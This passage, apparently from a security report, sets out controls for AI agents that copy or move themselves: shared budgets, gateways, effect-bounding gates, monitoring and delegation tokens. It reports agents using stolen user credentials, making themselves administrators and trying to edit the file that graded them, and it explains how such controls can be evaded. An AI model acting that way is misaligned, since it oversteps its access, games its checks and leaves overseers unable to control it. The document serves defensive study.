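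The named person also may not have authorised anything. In the July incident, agents used Hugging Face credentials that belonged to real users. If the log had recorded only the account holder, investigators would have traced the agents' actions to a victim.

### What the resource allows

A company can also enforce the limits in the service that the agent calls. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives an example in which two agents, each allowed to make one purchase, buy two items. If the task calls for one item, the shop or payment service should limit the whole task to one purchase.

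Even a shared limit can fail if the service doesn't check it correctly. Suppose $100 remains and two instances each request $80 at once. If the service reads the balance for both requests before it subtracts either amount, it will approve both and spend $160. The service has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step (an atomic operation). The second request then fails because only $20 remains. Wei and Xiong show that shared limits hold under this condition, but they have not yet measured their model in use.

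The budget also has to belong to something the agent cannot create. If every new task comes with $500 and the agent can open tasks, it can give itself more money without copying itself.

In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, a payment service accepts a payment from an invoice agent only if the agent and the person it acts for have the right roles, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70. These rules would restrict a copy of the agent as much as the original. But 20 instances could still make 20 payments of 5,000, so the service also needs a daily limit on their combined payments.

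For unusual or irreversible actions, the service can require a person's approval. This is a strong control when requests are rare. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading, and extra instances would make this worse. The paper recommends automatic limits for routine actions and, for exceptions, separate approval on a device the person trusts.

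### Checks between the agent and the resource

Many older services cannot enforce rules this detailed, so some designs put a separate program in front of them. In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu built, the agent submits each action to this program before carrying it out. The program can examine details of a request, such as an email's recipient, whereas an ordinary gateway might only decide whether the agent can use email at all. It refuses any action that no rule permits. It also records each unfamiliar type of action once, so that an administrator can decide whether to allow it. An agent may retry a refused action so often that recording every attempt would fill the database.

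This program is a gateway that checks every request, so it adds delay, and if it goes down, every agent that depends on it stops. Each workload also needs a helper program to obtain its identity, and the developers call this requirement their biggest obstacle to adoption. They acknowledge that simpler checks inside the agent's own program are enough when the agent has a small, fixed set of actions and nobody outside the company will need proof of what it did.

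The identity comes from workload attestation, so the checking program cannot tell apart two processes with the same identity. In the published example, the decision also goes back to the agent, which could ignore a refusal if it had a direct route to the email service. That service should therefore accept only requests with proof of approval.

Qin and colleagues put a similar gate around the agent itself. An operator writes down the agent's purpose, its prohibitions and a ceiling on its authority, and a hash of that document becomes the agent's identity. The model, memory and skills can change without changing the hash. The gate estimates the effects of each action and allows it only if

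estimated effects ≤ authority ceiling

where "≤" means that the action uses no type of authority the operator has not granted. The gate ignores the name that the agent gives an action. It is also meant to catch harmful combinations, such as reading a secret and then sending it over the network, even if each step would be acceptable alone. The agent can tighten its own limits, but only the operator's signature can loosen them.

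The paper proves that, over n checks,

P(any action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The bound's three terms are the chance that the gate underestimates an action's effects, the chance that something bypasses the gate, and the chance that somebody defeats the cryptography. None of them depends on how well the agent behaves, which is useful because security then depends on a fixed piece of software rather than an unpredictable model. However, the proof assumes that the agent cannot alter the gate, and Qin and colleagues note that no gate can correctly judge the effects of every possible program.

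In their experiment, two small models had to repair faulty code and were repeatedly told that their repairs had failed. Without the gate, they tried to edit protected files, such as the one that graded them, in 27% and 31% of runs. The gate blocked all such edits. The researchers then disguised 32 forbidden file operations. A filter based on names allowed 75% of them, and one that worked out where each file path led allowed 25%. A version that also checked which file the program opened allowed none.

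That best version watched only the files opened within a single process, not those opened by its child processes. Starting a child process is the simplest way for an agent to multiply, so an operator should confirm that this gap is closed before relying on such a gate. A copy that moves to another machine can also run without the gate. A remote service can check the hash of the operator's document, but it needs remote attestation to know that the gate is running.

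Any of these controls can also fail silently. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their components, meant to verify records, checked nothing for 50 days while its status showed as ready. An operator should regularly submit an action that the control ought to refuse and confirm that the control refuses it.

### The four approaches and the five cases

The table applies each approach to the five ways an agent can copy itself or move. The last column assumes that the service keeps one total for all instances.

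| Case | Behaviour monitoring | Configuration check | Delegation chain | Limits at the resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child process or sub-agent | Works if the collector links it to the job | May check only the parent | Narrows its access if it has its own token | It shares the parent's total |
| Second instance | May reveal cooperation between instances | Both instances pass | Both have the same authority if they share a token | It adds no spending power |
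| Copied harness, hosted model | No coverage outside the cluster | The new host can send a false report | A copied token may work until it expires | Stolen access still counts towards the total |
| Actions from another machine | Covers the outgoing connection, but not the other machine | Does not cover the other machine | The chain stays valid wherever the request comes from | The same total applies |
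| Copied weights | A volume limit may catch the transfer | The copy has no approved token | The copy has no delegated authority | The copy has no access to the company's services |

Limits that a service enforces on each account or task are the most dependable defence against copying because the service does not have to detect copies. It must still attribute each request to the right account or task, and the limits protect only services that enforce them. A model running on a third party's server can use any other service that accepts its requests.

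### Combining them

The approaches work well together when they address different failures. A configuration check can catch a substituted model that behaves normally, and behaviour monitoring can catch an approved model that follows a hidden instruction. Narrow delegation and resource limits reduce what either agent can do before somebody notices. Nguyen and Husain's results support combining approaches, since each added check mostly stopped attacks that the earlier ones had missed.

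Adding more checks helps much less if one event can disable all of them. AEGIS's collector, the configuration report and the gate in *Governed Individuation* all depend on the machine that runs the agent. If three such checks each missed 10% of attacks and their failures were independent, 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. But if 5% of attacks gave the agent root access, and root access disabled every check, at least 5% would get through. A limit that the payment service enforces on a different machine would still work if the agent gained root access on its own.

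Administrator accounts can create the same weakness. If one account can change the behaviour lists, the approved configurations and the spending limits, an agent that takes over that account can remove them all. In July, agents made themselves administrators. The company should put each of these settings under a different account and keep all of those accounts out of the agent's reach.

A wrong description of the task can also undermine several controls at once. If a language model interprets "help with the release" as permission to publish it, the behaviour list and the delegation token may both contain that mistake. A person should therefore review the permissions for high-risk tasks before the system uses them.

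### Deployments A and B

In deployment A, the company should rely mainly on the repository, the build system and the cloud account to limit its coding agent. The repository should require a person to approve changes to the main branch, and no agent account should be able to give that approval. Asking for approval once, when a change is complete, is better than asking about every command. The company's own task system should assign budgets, so that new instances and sub-agents draw on the same budget.

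Central token exchange suits this company better than offline tokens, because the company runs most of the services and will want to revoke access quickly. A behaviour list should focus on files, network addresses and data volumes, since a coding agent constantly runs new commands. Checking the system prompt and tools is worthwhile, but the company has to trust the provider about which model is answering.

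These controls let the company tie authority to Maria's task and limit the total effect of everything that acts under that authority. The company cannot tie the authority to one known agent, but this is acceptable for most coding work because an extra instance gains little.

Deployment B can already support a configuration check with hardware evidence, which is stronger than a report from an unmeasured host. To monitor behaviour, the operator has to run the collector inside the confidential virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the agent. Otherwise, an agent with root there could switch the collector off.

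The most useful addition is an hourly limit on how many records can be read from the service that holds the customer data, because attestation would control only which virtual machine could use the service. If the agent normally needs 50 records an hour, the service could allow 200 across all instances and require a person's approval for more. A hijacked agent, or a copy with access to the original's key, would then need about three weeks to read 100,000 records.
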